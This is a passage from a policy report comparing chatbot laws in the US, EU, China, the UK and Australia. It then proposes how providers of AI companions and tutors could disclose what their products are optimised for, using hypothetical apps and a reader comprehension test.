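A school can't easily run that test itself. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes given earlier, detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 pupils in each group, and more if the school assigns whole classes. But a school can look for a large gap between how pupils perform with the tool and without it. At the end of a unit, a teacher could take two similar classes, one that practised with the tutor and one that used textbooks, and give both a ten-minute paper quiz on similar problems. Suppose the tutor class averages 85% in practice and 45% on the quiz, while the textbook class averages 60% and 55%. Two classes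 are too few to prove that the tutor did harm, but the teacher would have good reason to check the chat logs for how many pupils were asking for the answer.

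## Identifying the duties that existing law imposes

No American chatbot law requires a provider to say what its companion or tutor is optimised for. The EU and China come closer, but the EU's rule requires model developers to tell only regulators, and China's requires only a general statement of purpose. A school that wants to see a tutor's usage targets therefore has to negotiate for them.

The table below sorts duties into five kinds. Besides AI-status notices and objective disclosure, they are:

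- safety-protocol rules, which make providers plan for dangerous conversations, usually about suicide, and sometimes publish the plan
- limits on engagement features, which restrict what a product may do to keep people talking
- reporting rules, which give an authority figures or documents

| Law | In force | AI-status notice | Safety protocol | Engagement features | Reports to authorities | Objective disclosure |
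|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Since November 5, 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Required, but not published | No limit | None | None |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 1, 2026 | If users might be misled, and for known minors | Required and published | Break reminders for minors | Yearly from July 2027, on suicide risk | None |
| New York's S9051B | From January 1, 2027 | None | None | Limits for minors | None | None |
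| Ten other state laws | Hawaii's now, the rest in 2027 | All ten | All ten, some published | Limits for minors in most | Not a shared duty | None |
| US deception law (FTC Act, Section 5) | Yes | None | None | No specific limit | None | None, but any claim must be true |
| EU AI Act | In stages since February 2025 | Unless it is obvious | None for chatbots as such | Bans harmful manipulation | Model documents on request | To regulators only, about the model |
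| China's rules on human-like AI and on algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety assessments | General purpose only |
| Australia's online safety rules | Yes | None | Protections for children | No specific limit | When the regulator demands them | None |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, for some chatbots | None | Risk assessments | Providers must assess them for children | When the regulator demands them | None |

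### What an AI-status notice leaves out

Notices are the most common duty because they are cheap and easy to check, and they are sometimes needed. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of a draft of SB 243 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how testers easily got a customer-service bot to pose as a human in a mock call from a dermatology office. A patient who received such a call would want to know that the caller was a bot.

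But Sahandi and Banks's survey suggests that many people who grow attached to a companion already know it is an AI. SB 243 requires the general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, so an adult using an app called "My AI Girlfriend" might never see the notice. That condition is sensible for a rule meant to stop people from mistaking an AI for a human.

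Legislators also hope that repeated notices will curb excessive use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing conversations, but these reminders may come too late to curb excessive use. The Assembly committee put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day, so someone who did all of that in one sitting would stop about an hour before the first reminder was due.

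### What California took out of SB 243

California considered going much further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes two provisions in the March 2025 version of the bill that related to what a companion is optimised for. Operators (the statute's word for providers) would have had to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". They would also have had to undergo regular third-party audits of their compliance.

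Both provisions were still in the bill in July, and the audit requirement had become stricter. The auditor now had to be independent, as the Senate committee had suggested, and the operator had to publish a high-level summary of the results. Neither provision is in California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13. The Future of Privacy Forum saw the removal of the audit as a sign that states preferred notices and protocols to closer oversight.

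Even the July draft would not have required a provider to explain how it chose between versions. The engagement rule was also crude, because it could have applied to a tutor that invites a pupil to practise again tomorrow. But an auditor checking that rule would have had good reason to ask how the provider tuned its product, and the public might have learned some of the answer. California has since returned to audits with SB 1119, a children's safety law that Newsom signed in September 2026.

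The reports also became less informative. Under the July draft, operators would have had to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often a companion raised the subject itself. The enacted law instead requires operators to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service and to describe their protocols. It also limits the reports to the listed information, so the office can't use them to ask about session lengths or release decisions.

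The July draft exempted only bots used for customer service. The final law also exempts bots used only for business operations, productivity or technical assistance, some video-game characters, and voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent technology companies, opposed the July draft, but that doesn't prove they wrote the exemptions.

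OpenAI's part in drafting later rules is clearer. According to a subsequent analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to propose a ballot measure that would have set up a comprehensive framework for chatbots. Common Sense had earlier sponsored AB 1064, a stricter bill for minors, which Newsom vetoed because he thought it might amount to a total ban.

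SB 243's one strong enforcement provision lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can sue over a missing crisis protocol, for example, but the law gives them no claim against a provider for tuning a companion to keep them talking.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), the law covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue. It requires notices and reasonable efforts to detect and respond to self-harm, but doesn't restrict how a companion keeps users' attention.

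The second law, S9051B, does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported. Its text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that providers may not offer to minors:

- Two concern pretending to be a person. The system may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel, or deceive minors about being a machine.
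- Six concern acting like a friend. They cover claiming a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority, giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, using personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago, and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.
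- Three concern dangerous content, such as encouragement of self-harm, of secrecy or isolation, or of sexually explicit conduct.
- One concerns engagement.

The law covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. A provider must withhold all twelve features from a user until it has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. Under the law's default method, the user's word alone isn't enough. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

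The engagement clause bans only outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A provider may therefore optimise a child's companion for engagement as long as the results don't override its guardrails. The law doesn't define those guardrails, and a provider that sets few has fewer to override. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version, called the wording "vague and circular". The objection has merit, because an inspector reading a chat log can see that a companion kept a child talking past midnight, but not whether the provider selected it for doing so, and the law doesn't require the provider to disclose this.

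The other clauses may do more to limit engagement. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the sponsor complained in a memo about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave them. A companion that told a child it would be lonely without her would break the rule on emotional appeals, whatever the reason for the message. But an offer such as "Shall I show you a trick for question six?" would probably be lawful, even if the provider had kept that line because it lengthened sessions.

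The rules may prohibit useful behaviour. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa repeats, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The memory rule may stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. California's SB 243 and most other state laws require reasonable measures against many of the harms they address, whereas New York bans the features outright.

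CCIA (2026) asked New York to cover only children under 13 and said the bill did not account for the state's 2025 companion law. The legislature kept the age limit at 18 and added a clause that leaves the 2025 law in force. Asking unprompted questions about feelings could therefore bring a companion under the 2025 law and, if the user is 15, violate the new one. CCIA's opponents shaped the bill more directly. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* says Gonzalez developed it with Common Sense Media and the office of the attorney general, who will now enforce it.

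### The other states, and Congress

By September 2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect during 2027. The comparison predates S9051B, so its entry for New York describes the 2025 law.

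All twelve require some form of notice about whether the user is talking to an AI, and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The transparency duties that Tobey and colleagues describe require providers to disclose whether the user is talking to an AI and, in some states, what the crisis protocol is. None requires providers to disclose how they train the system or choose what to release.

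The laws differ more in their treatment of minors. Most require reasonable measures against manipulative engagement, such as points or rewards for continued use. The final version of SB 243 has no such rule, and New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's have no extra duties for minors. Connecticut bars a provider from offering minors a companion if the provider could reasonably foresee that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions. Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, but Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

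The laws also differ in which bots they cover. Most apply to bots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, apart from exempt uses. A plain tutor with no name or backstory might therefore have duties in Colorado but not in Washington.

Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on August 11, 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect them to influence enforcement. Such rules can define "reasonable measure". For instance, they could require providers to document how they tested reward features, which would give investigators records to review.

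Congress could replace much of this patchwork, but had not done so by the end of the summer. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) recorded in late August that the KIDS Act had passed the House, while Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had passed in committee. The SAFE BOTs Act would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.

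President Trump has also pressed states not to regulate AI. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so providers still have to comply with the laws in the table.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A provider that voluntarily describes its objectives must do so truthfully. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Under FTC policy since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that users were harmed.

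Suppose a companion's website says, "We optimise for your wellbeing, never for time spent." An investigator obtains the release notes and finds that the provider chose its last four versions by how many users returned within a week. The provider might be able to defend "never for time spent", because return visits don't measure time spent. It probably couldn't defend "We optimise for your wellbeing" unless it had also measured wellbeing and used the results in its decisions.

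"We care about you" is closer to the ordinary boasting that courts allow in advertising. A claim about results also needs evidence, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. For example, "Clinically shown to reduce loneliness" would need a study that showed this.

These cases remain possible under the present administration. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. In January 2025 the agency concluded a case against DoNotPay over claims about its "robot lawyer". States also have their own deception laws, and in October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

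Deception law is much weaker against a provider that doesn't say what its product is optimised for. An omission can be deceptive, but usually because it makes something else misleading. If the companion's website had promised only "someone to talk to", an investigator would have to argue that this implied something about how the company chose the companion's replies.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

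The FTC has proposed an argument of just that kind, for a different purpose. On July 1, 2026, it published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and invited comments until the end of the month. The statement's main targets are political bias and state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination and is separate from the state's chatbot law. In the announcement, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked for people's experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026).

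The reasoning is broader than that. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets it out step by step:

- Companies have marketed AI, openly and by implication, as a tool that gives the best answer it reasonably can.
- Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue what they asked for, and have come to trust it on subjects including education, health and personal relationships.
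- A company that deliberately steers its system towards "objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect", without saying so, probably deceives them.
- Honest mistakes and "hallucinations" don't count, because nobody chose them.

A student might ask her AI tutor whether she is ready for tomorrow's test. She is, but the provider has tuned the tutor for return visits, so it tells her that she needs another session. She gets an inaccurate answer about her own learning because of an objective she doesn't know about. This example fits the FTC's argument at least as well as the political ones do.

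The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy fits less well when a companion coaxes a user to stay after they say goodbye. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" isn't a wrong answer, and someone who opened the app for company may have expected such a message. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) interprets the proposal as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", which could include engagement, but the FTC has not proposed to use it that way.

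The proposal also comes close to requiring companies that steer their systems to disclose those systems' objectives. A company can avoid deceiving people by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model", provided it makes clear that it puts other objectives ahead of what users asked for or would expect. Boilerplate or a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) adds that companies would have to repeat the disclosure. The FTC gives little guidance on the wording. A company that isn't steering its systems would not have to disclose anything.

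Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects to the first step, arguing that the idea of an implied promise about the whole industry's outputs departs from the FTC's own deception policy. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to companions, because it is hard to say what a lonely user has been promised, whereas "the best output possible" has a fairly definite meaning for a tax question.

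He also thinks that letting companies cure deception through disclosure undermines the FTC's case against state laws. The FTC suggests that federal law overrides a state law that forces companies to deceive people. But if a company can follow the state law and tell its users that it is doing so, it can obey both laws. Even if finalised, the statement would be guidance about how the FTC reads an existing law, and a court could disagree.

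### Rules outside the United States

The EU's AI Act has a notice rule much like California's. Under Article 50, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and the amendment the EU adopted that summer left it in place. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider the age of their intended users, so a provider whose users are ten years old would be unwise to rely on the exception, even if an adult might find it obvious that a cartoon robot with "AI" in its name is an AI.

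Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, when they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend the distortion, so it can cover systems that learn to manipulate without being designed to. But significant harm is a high threshold. A companion that keeps a student up an hour late once is unlikely to meet it, though it might if this happened every night for a term.

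An annex to the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to disclose what an AI companion or tutor is optimised for. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" and give it to the authorities on request, though some open-source models are exempt. This covers the model a companion runs on, but not the persona, notifications or A/B tests that the companion's provider adds later.

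EU consumer law also prohibits misleading commercial claims, so a company that makes false promises about wellbeing takes a legal risk. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design, but the Act imposes no duties yet.

China has gone furthest in regulating design objectives. Its rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. A draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on obstructing users who want to leave. A separate regulation from 2022 requires companies that use recommendation algorithms, including those that generate content, to publicise the algorithms' basic principles and purposes.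 A company could arguably comply by giving the purpose as "to provide emotional companionship", but users would not learn from this which version of the system the company prefers when companionship and wellbeing conflict.

Australian and UK laws focus on harmful content. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. The eSafety Commissioner can also demand answers from providers, and in October 2025 ordered four companion companies to explain how they protect children. The Commissioner could use that power to ask about engagement targets, but the answers go to the regulator first.

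The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web and chatbots on services where users share content with each other. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act to the one-to-one chatbots it did not cover. Services likely to attract children must assess, among other risks, those from features that affect how much children use the service. A provider can't do this honestly without examining what it optimised those features for, but most providers don't have to publish their findings.

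### A homework assistant under three sets of rules

Pip is a hypothetical homework assistant for pupils aged 11 to 16. It appears as a cheerful fox, explains maths, remembers previous sessions and chats about friends if a pupil brings them up. Its provider rents the model from a larger company and releases whichever version of Pip most pupils return to within a week. The provider knows its users' ages.

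Pip's duties depend partly on whether it legally counts as a companion. It probably does under California's SB 243, which covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned, before the bill became law, that "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students and keep up a dialogue could qualify. In New York, S9051B will cover Pip from January because Pip gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The law exempts some research and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else, and Pip can. The EU's notice rule doesn't depend on whether Pip is a companion.

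| What Pip or its provider does | New York, from January 2027 | California, under SB 243 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I'm Pip, your tutor" | Risky, as a claim to a professional role | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says "You were worried about your test yesterday. Feeling better?" | Banned, for the old personal information and the unprompted question | Allowed, but suggests a companion | Allowed by the AI Act |
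| Says "I'm so proud of you" | Risky, as flattery or a claim to feelings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tells pupils that Pip is an AI | At the start and every three hours, if the 2025 law applies | Required for known minors | Required unless obvious |
| Publishes its suicide protocol | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Releases the version with most return visits | Allowed, unless its outputs override the guardrails | Allowed | Allowed, unless it manipulates pupils and is likely to do significant harm |
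| Explains that release rule to parents | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York regulates how Pip behaves in great detail. The provider may have to remove the fox's expressions of pride, its memory of yesterday's worries and perhaps the word "tutor". According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, which is a fair description of Pip's case. But the provider could make all these changes and still choose between versions of Pip by how often users return.

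In Europe, a version of Pip that schools used to mark pupils' work or decide what they should study next could also count as a high-risk system. Its documentation would then have to state what the whole system is designed to optimise for. But those rules don't apply yet, and the documentation would again be for the authorities.

Suppose the provider adds the sentence "Pip is optimised for learning, not screen time" to its website. In all three places, that claim would do more than any of the chatbot laws to expose the release rule to legal challenge, because an investigator could compare it with the provider's records. The provider's lawyer might well advise deleting the claim, which would not change Pip itself.

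## Writing the disclosure and testing it on readers

Providers have no standard form for disclosing what their companions or tutors are optimised for, whether they do so voluntarily or because a future law requires it. The nearest models come from social media, where the EU and Minnesota require companies to explain how they rank posts. Two American bills would also require chatbot companies to publish regular assessments of harm. None of these fits a companion exactly, but together they cover most of what a disclosure would need.

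### What social media companies have to explain

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. Platforms must set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several rankings must also let people switch between them at any time.

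The rule about relative importance is the part most worth copying, because a list of signals alone doesn't show which one wins.

The Act's vague wording is not worth copying. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Act, and notes that nobody has defined "plain and intelligible language" or "most significant", so platforms and auditors have developed their own interpretations. Plain language can also be false. In a test the paper cites, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

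Minnesota asks for numbers. Under Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must publish, among other things:

- how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights these against other signals
- how much time people spend on the platform, at eight points from the 10th percentile of users to the 99.9th
- how many notifications it sends, with separate figures for each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.
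- every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with the conditions and results

The percentiles matter because averages hide heavy users. If 90 people spend ten minutes a day with a companion and ten people spend five hours, the average is 39 minutes, although nobody's daily use is close to that.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* also stops platforms from inferring "expressed preferences" from time spent, comments or shares. A preference has to be considered, specific and unambiguous. By that standard, someone who talks to a companion until one in the morning hasn't expressed a preference for long conversations. They would express a preference about length by answering a question about when they would like the conversation to end.

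Minnesota legislators have also proposed bills that would require long-term holdout tests, in which a company keeps some users on an older design and compares them with everyone else. According to the bill tracker track.mn, one Senate bill would make platforms publish the results for both groups. Long-term tests would suit companions particularly well, because a one-week test favours whatever appeals to people at first.

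Minnesota's rules on experiments need more adaptation for chatbots. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to describe the test in which users of the version called HH were more likely to return daily. But Minnesota requires platforms to report how each experiment affected users' engagement with posts that those users consider good or bad, and a private conversation contains no such posts. A chatbot rule would have to cover effects on mood, dependence or learning instead.

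A feed also chooses among posts that already exist, so a company can often say which criterion put a post at the top. A companion writes a new reply each time, and most of the choices that shaped that reply were made months earlier in training. Chai's early system was an exception, because it ranked several candidate replies much as a feed ranks posts. For most companions, an honest explanation has to cover how the provider trained and selected the system, because nobody can reliably say why it wrote a particular sentence.

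### What two chatbot bills would add

Three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, have drafted a model law for states. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would require providers, every month, to assess their chatbots for risks of harm and to publish the information that the state's attorney general specifies. The attorney general would also choose the measures.

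The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), dated July 9, would require providers to assess risks including "emotional dependence" and "compulsive usage" each month. Providers would publish information about the assessments at least quarterly, using measures that the Federal Trade Commission would set within a year of enactment.

It is better to publish survey results quarterly than monthly. Suppose 4% of users are emotionally dependent and the provider surveys 1,000 of them each month. By chance alone, most monthly results would fall anywhere between about 2.8% and 5.2%, and journalists would report rises and falls that hadn't happened. Pooling three months of results narrows the range to about 3.3% to 4.7%.

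Both bills cover risks to users, but neither covers how the provider chooses which version to release. A company could report a dependence rate of 4% without mentioning that it always releases the version with the most return visits. Because the rate describes only the current product, a parent would also want to know the release rule, which gives some idea of what the next version will be like.

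### What providers say now

Companies already publish a good deal about their aims, but much of it can't be proved wrong. OpenAI's August 2025 statement, discussed earlier, includes some claims an investigator could check and others too vague to check.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, have a different limitation because they set standards for how a model should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and the constitution says Claude shouldn't foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. A clingy reply from Claude would show that the model had fallen short of the standard, but not that Anthropic had misstated its aims. Either company could make its standard testable by adding a rule such as "We don't release a model that discourages people from leaving in more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations."

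Character.AI's statements during its bankruptcy show the same mixture. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Colin Adams, on safety and makes a definite promise about children's accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes an older promise from the company's privacy policy.

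| Statement | Could someone show it was false? | What the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "Our goals are aligned with yours" | No | None, since it doesn't say which goals |
| OpenAI: what matters is whether people leave "having done what you came for" | Only with difficulty | Notes of a release where this conflicted with another measure |
| OpenAI: we look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly | Yes | Internal reports |
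| Anthropic: Claude shouldn't foster unhealthy reliance | No, because it is a standard | Replies could show that Claude doesn't meet it |
| Character.AI: safety "has remained a priority" | No | None, since a priority can come last |
| Character.AI: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" | Yes | A contract of sale |
| Character.AI: no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer | Yes | The transferred database |

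*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek say on their websites and in technical documents with their chatbots' responses. It covered users' rights and welfare, but not engagement. None of the four companies named a person or board in charge of responsible AI on its website. The technical documents contained little about how the companies protect individual users, though OpenAI's covered emotional dependency.

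The chatbots' answers are further evidence that providers shouldn't rely on their products to make the disclosure. When asked whether personal data is used to train future models, GPT-4o said that OpenAI uses conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said that OpenAI may use them unless users opt out. A user who believed GPT-4o would have had no reason to look for the opt-out setting. When someone asks a companion what it is optimised for, the safest reply is a link to a dated page written by a person.

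### What to include, and for whom

An adequate disclosure covers the objective at each stage, the measures behind it, how the provider settles conflicts, how it makes money, what happened to users, what the provider doesn't know, and when any of this last changed. Most of this information comes from the inventory of records described earlier.

The disclosure should also say whether its list of measures is complete. Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, examined how six companies, including Amazon and Google, explain their rankings to businesses. They had to drop the word "all" from a question about the main parameters because no company explicitly said its list was complete. A provider that also considers return visits can truthfully say "We consider user ratings", but it can't truthfully list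 only user ratings and add "These are the only measures that decide our releases".

One document can't serve every reader. Sovrano and colleagues found 52 linked pages about ranking at Google, averaging 1,680 words, and three at Yahoo, averaging 174. Google's pages total about 87,000 words and Yahoo's about 520. An auditor may need a disclosure as long as Google's, but a parent choosing an app won't read it. The provider should therefore write three versions from the same records.

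| Content | One-line notice for users | Page for parents and schools | Technical file for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What decides releases | Each stage in a sentence or two, with priorities in order | Every signal, its weight, and how much it varies between replies |
| Measures | Left out | What each one counts, and over how long | Exact definitions and survey questions |
| Conflicts | Which measure wins | The rule, and the last time it changed a decision | Results for every candidate, released or not |
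| Revenue | Left out | How the company earns money, and whether longer use earns it more | Usage targets and bonus criteria |
| Results | Left out | Time spent by light and heavy users, and effects on wellbeing or learning | Full studies, including unfavourable ones |
| Known gaps | Left out | What the company hasn't measured, and in whom | Questions that suppliers haven't answered |
| Date and changes | Date, with a link to the page | Date and latest change | Every earlier version |

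The three versions can differ in detail but not in substance. If the technical file shows that the company decides what to release based on return visits, a one-line notice about "your feedback" is misleading, even if the company also uses feedback in training. Schools buying a tutor will also ask about tests and comparison groups, and the page can answer those questions in the same way.

### A weak disclosure and a strong one

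Wren is an invented companion app for adults, with 400,000 monthly users. Its provider might publish this:

> Wren is designed with your wellbeing at heart. We learn from our community's feedback to make every chat more supportive, and we never optimise for time spent. In our latest survey, 83% of users said Wren helps them feel less lonely.

The same provider, with the same product and the same survey, could instead publish this page:

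> We charge $10 a month, so we earn more when people stay subscribed. We train Wren towards replies that pass our safety checks and that users rate highly, in that order. We don't reward replies for keeping a conversation going. To choose a new version, we give each candidate to 2,000 randomly chosen users for four weeks. We release the version that the most users come back to in the fourth week, unless more than 5% of its users say they find it hard to stop. We use no other measure to decide. Since January we have tested 12 versions and released three. In May we dropped the version with the most return visits, because 8% of its users found it hard to stop. Half of our users spend less than 20 minutes a day with Wren. One in ten spends more than two hours, and one in a hundred more than five. In our latest survey, we asked 20,000 current users, and 83% of the 1,500 who replied said Wren helps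 them feel less lonely. We didn't ask people who had left, and we haven't compared users with similar people who don't use Wren. We don't know whether Wren makes people less lonely over time. We last changed this disclosure on November 2, 2026, when we lengthened our tests from one week to four.

The one-line notice could read, "Wren is an AI. We release the version most people return to, unless over 5% find it hard to stop."

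Every sentence in the weak version could be true. "Designed with your wellbeing at heart" describes an intention, and the strong version replaces it with a rule that an auditor can check against 12 test results. Readers can also object to the rule. They might reasonably think that five per cent of 400,000 users, or 20,000 people, is far too many to find an app hard to stop using.

A provider that optimises for return visits can truthfully say "We never optimise for time spent", because return visits aren't a measure of time. The strong version of the disclosure names the measure the provider does use and states that no other measure is decisive. It also describes training and release separately, because "we learn from our community's feedback" could refer to either. The sentence about subscriptions shows readers why a provider might be tempted to relax its limit.

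Both versions give the same survey result, but only the strong one gives the number of people who replied. The 83% amounts to 1,245 people, or about 6% of those the provider asked. People who didn't reply may have been just as happy, but the figure can't show that. The strong version's time figures also show a reader who uses Wren for three hours every night how unusual that is, which an average of 45 minutes wouldn't.

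Some details belong only in the technical file, such as whether the 5% limit on users reporting difficulty stopping applies to the measured rate or to the top of its margin of error. With 2,000 users in each test, a version with a measured rate of 4.5% could have a true rate of about 3.6% to 5.4%. Applying the limit to the top of that range is stricter, and would have blocked this version.

### Whether notices work

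Even a good disclosure may have few readers. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that offered their first-born child as payment. Shorter text doesn't necessarily help. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that simpler formats and a warning label had little or no effect on what people understood or how much personal information they would share.

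Disclosure hasn't always helped readers with money at stake either. Sovrano and colleagues describe a 2022 study for the European Commission on the rules requiring platforms to explain their rankings to the businesses that depend on them. Amazon, Facebook and Google had all made changes, but over half of the business users saw no improvement in the transparency of terms and ranking practices. A business whose income depends on its ranking has a much stronger reason to study the explanation than someone downloading an AI companion.

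People at least see reminders that appear during a conversation. Both People-First bills would require a notice before the chatbot's first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. The notice's text would have to be at least as large as the largest text on the screen.

Reminders could harm some people who already know that they are talking to software. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that repeated reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who opened the app because no person was available would be reminded of that every hour. The argument is based on earlier research on companions, not a trial of reminders, so it doesn't show how often they backfire. It is a good reason to run such a trial before making an hourly notice compulsory.

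A notice about objectives could also backfire by sounding like a recommendation. "We release the version most people return to" is meant as a warning, but readers may take it as praise, as they would "our most popular dish" on a menu. A provider can't tell how readers will take the sentence just by rereading it.

The one-line notice should therefore appear at sign-up, at the point of payment and in the settings, where people are making a decision. Repeating it every hour would add little. The longer page will mostly reach schools, journalists, researchers and a few determined parents. That may be enough to change what a company does, because one reporter who understands a release rule can explain it to thousands of users who never open the page.

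### A comprehension test with a pass mark

Sovrano and colleagues offer a starting point, a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on the EU's rules for explaining rankings, such as whether the text explains why some parameters matter more than others. Three legal experts and more than 130 other people then assessed the six companies' documents, which varied considerably in clarity. The researchers also built automated tools, some using ChatGPT, and considered them promising substitutes for human judges. A provider could use such a tool to find gaps in a draft at almost no cost.

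But someone can agree that a page explains the release rule and still misunderstand it. The better test is to make readers apply the rule. For Wren, a tester could recruit 200 adults who resemble its users, show half of them the strong page and half the weak one, and ask:

1. Version A brings back 60% of users, and 3% find it hard to stop. Version B brings back 70%, and 4% find it hard to stop. Which would the company release?
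2. Version C brings back 60%, and 3% find it hard to stop. Version D brings back 70%, and 8% find it hard to stop. Which would the company release?
3. Has the company shown that Wren makes people less lonely over time?
4. Does the release rule make you think better of Wren, worse, or neither?

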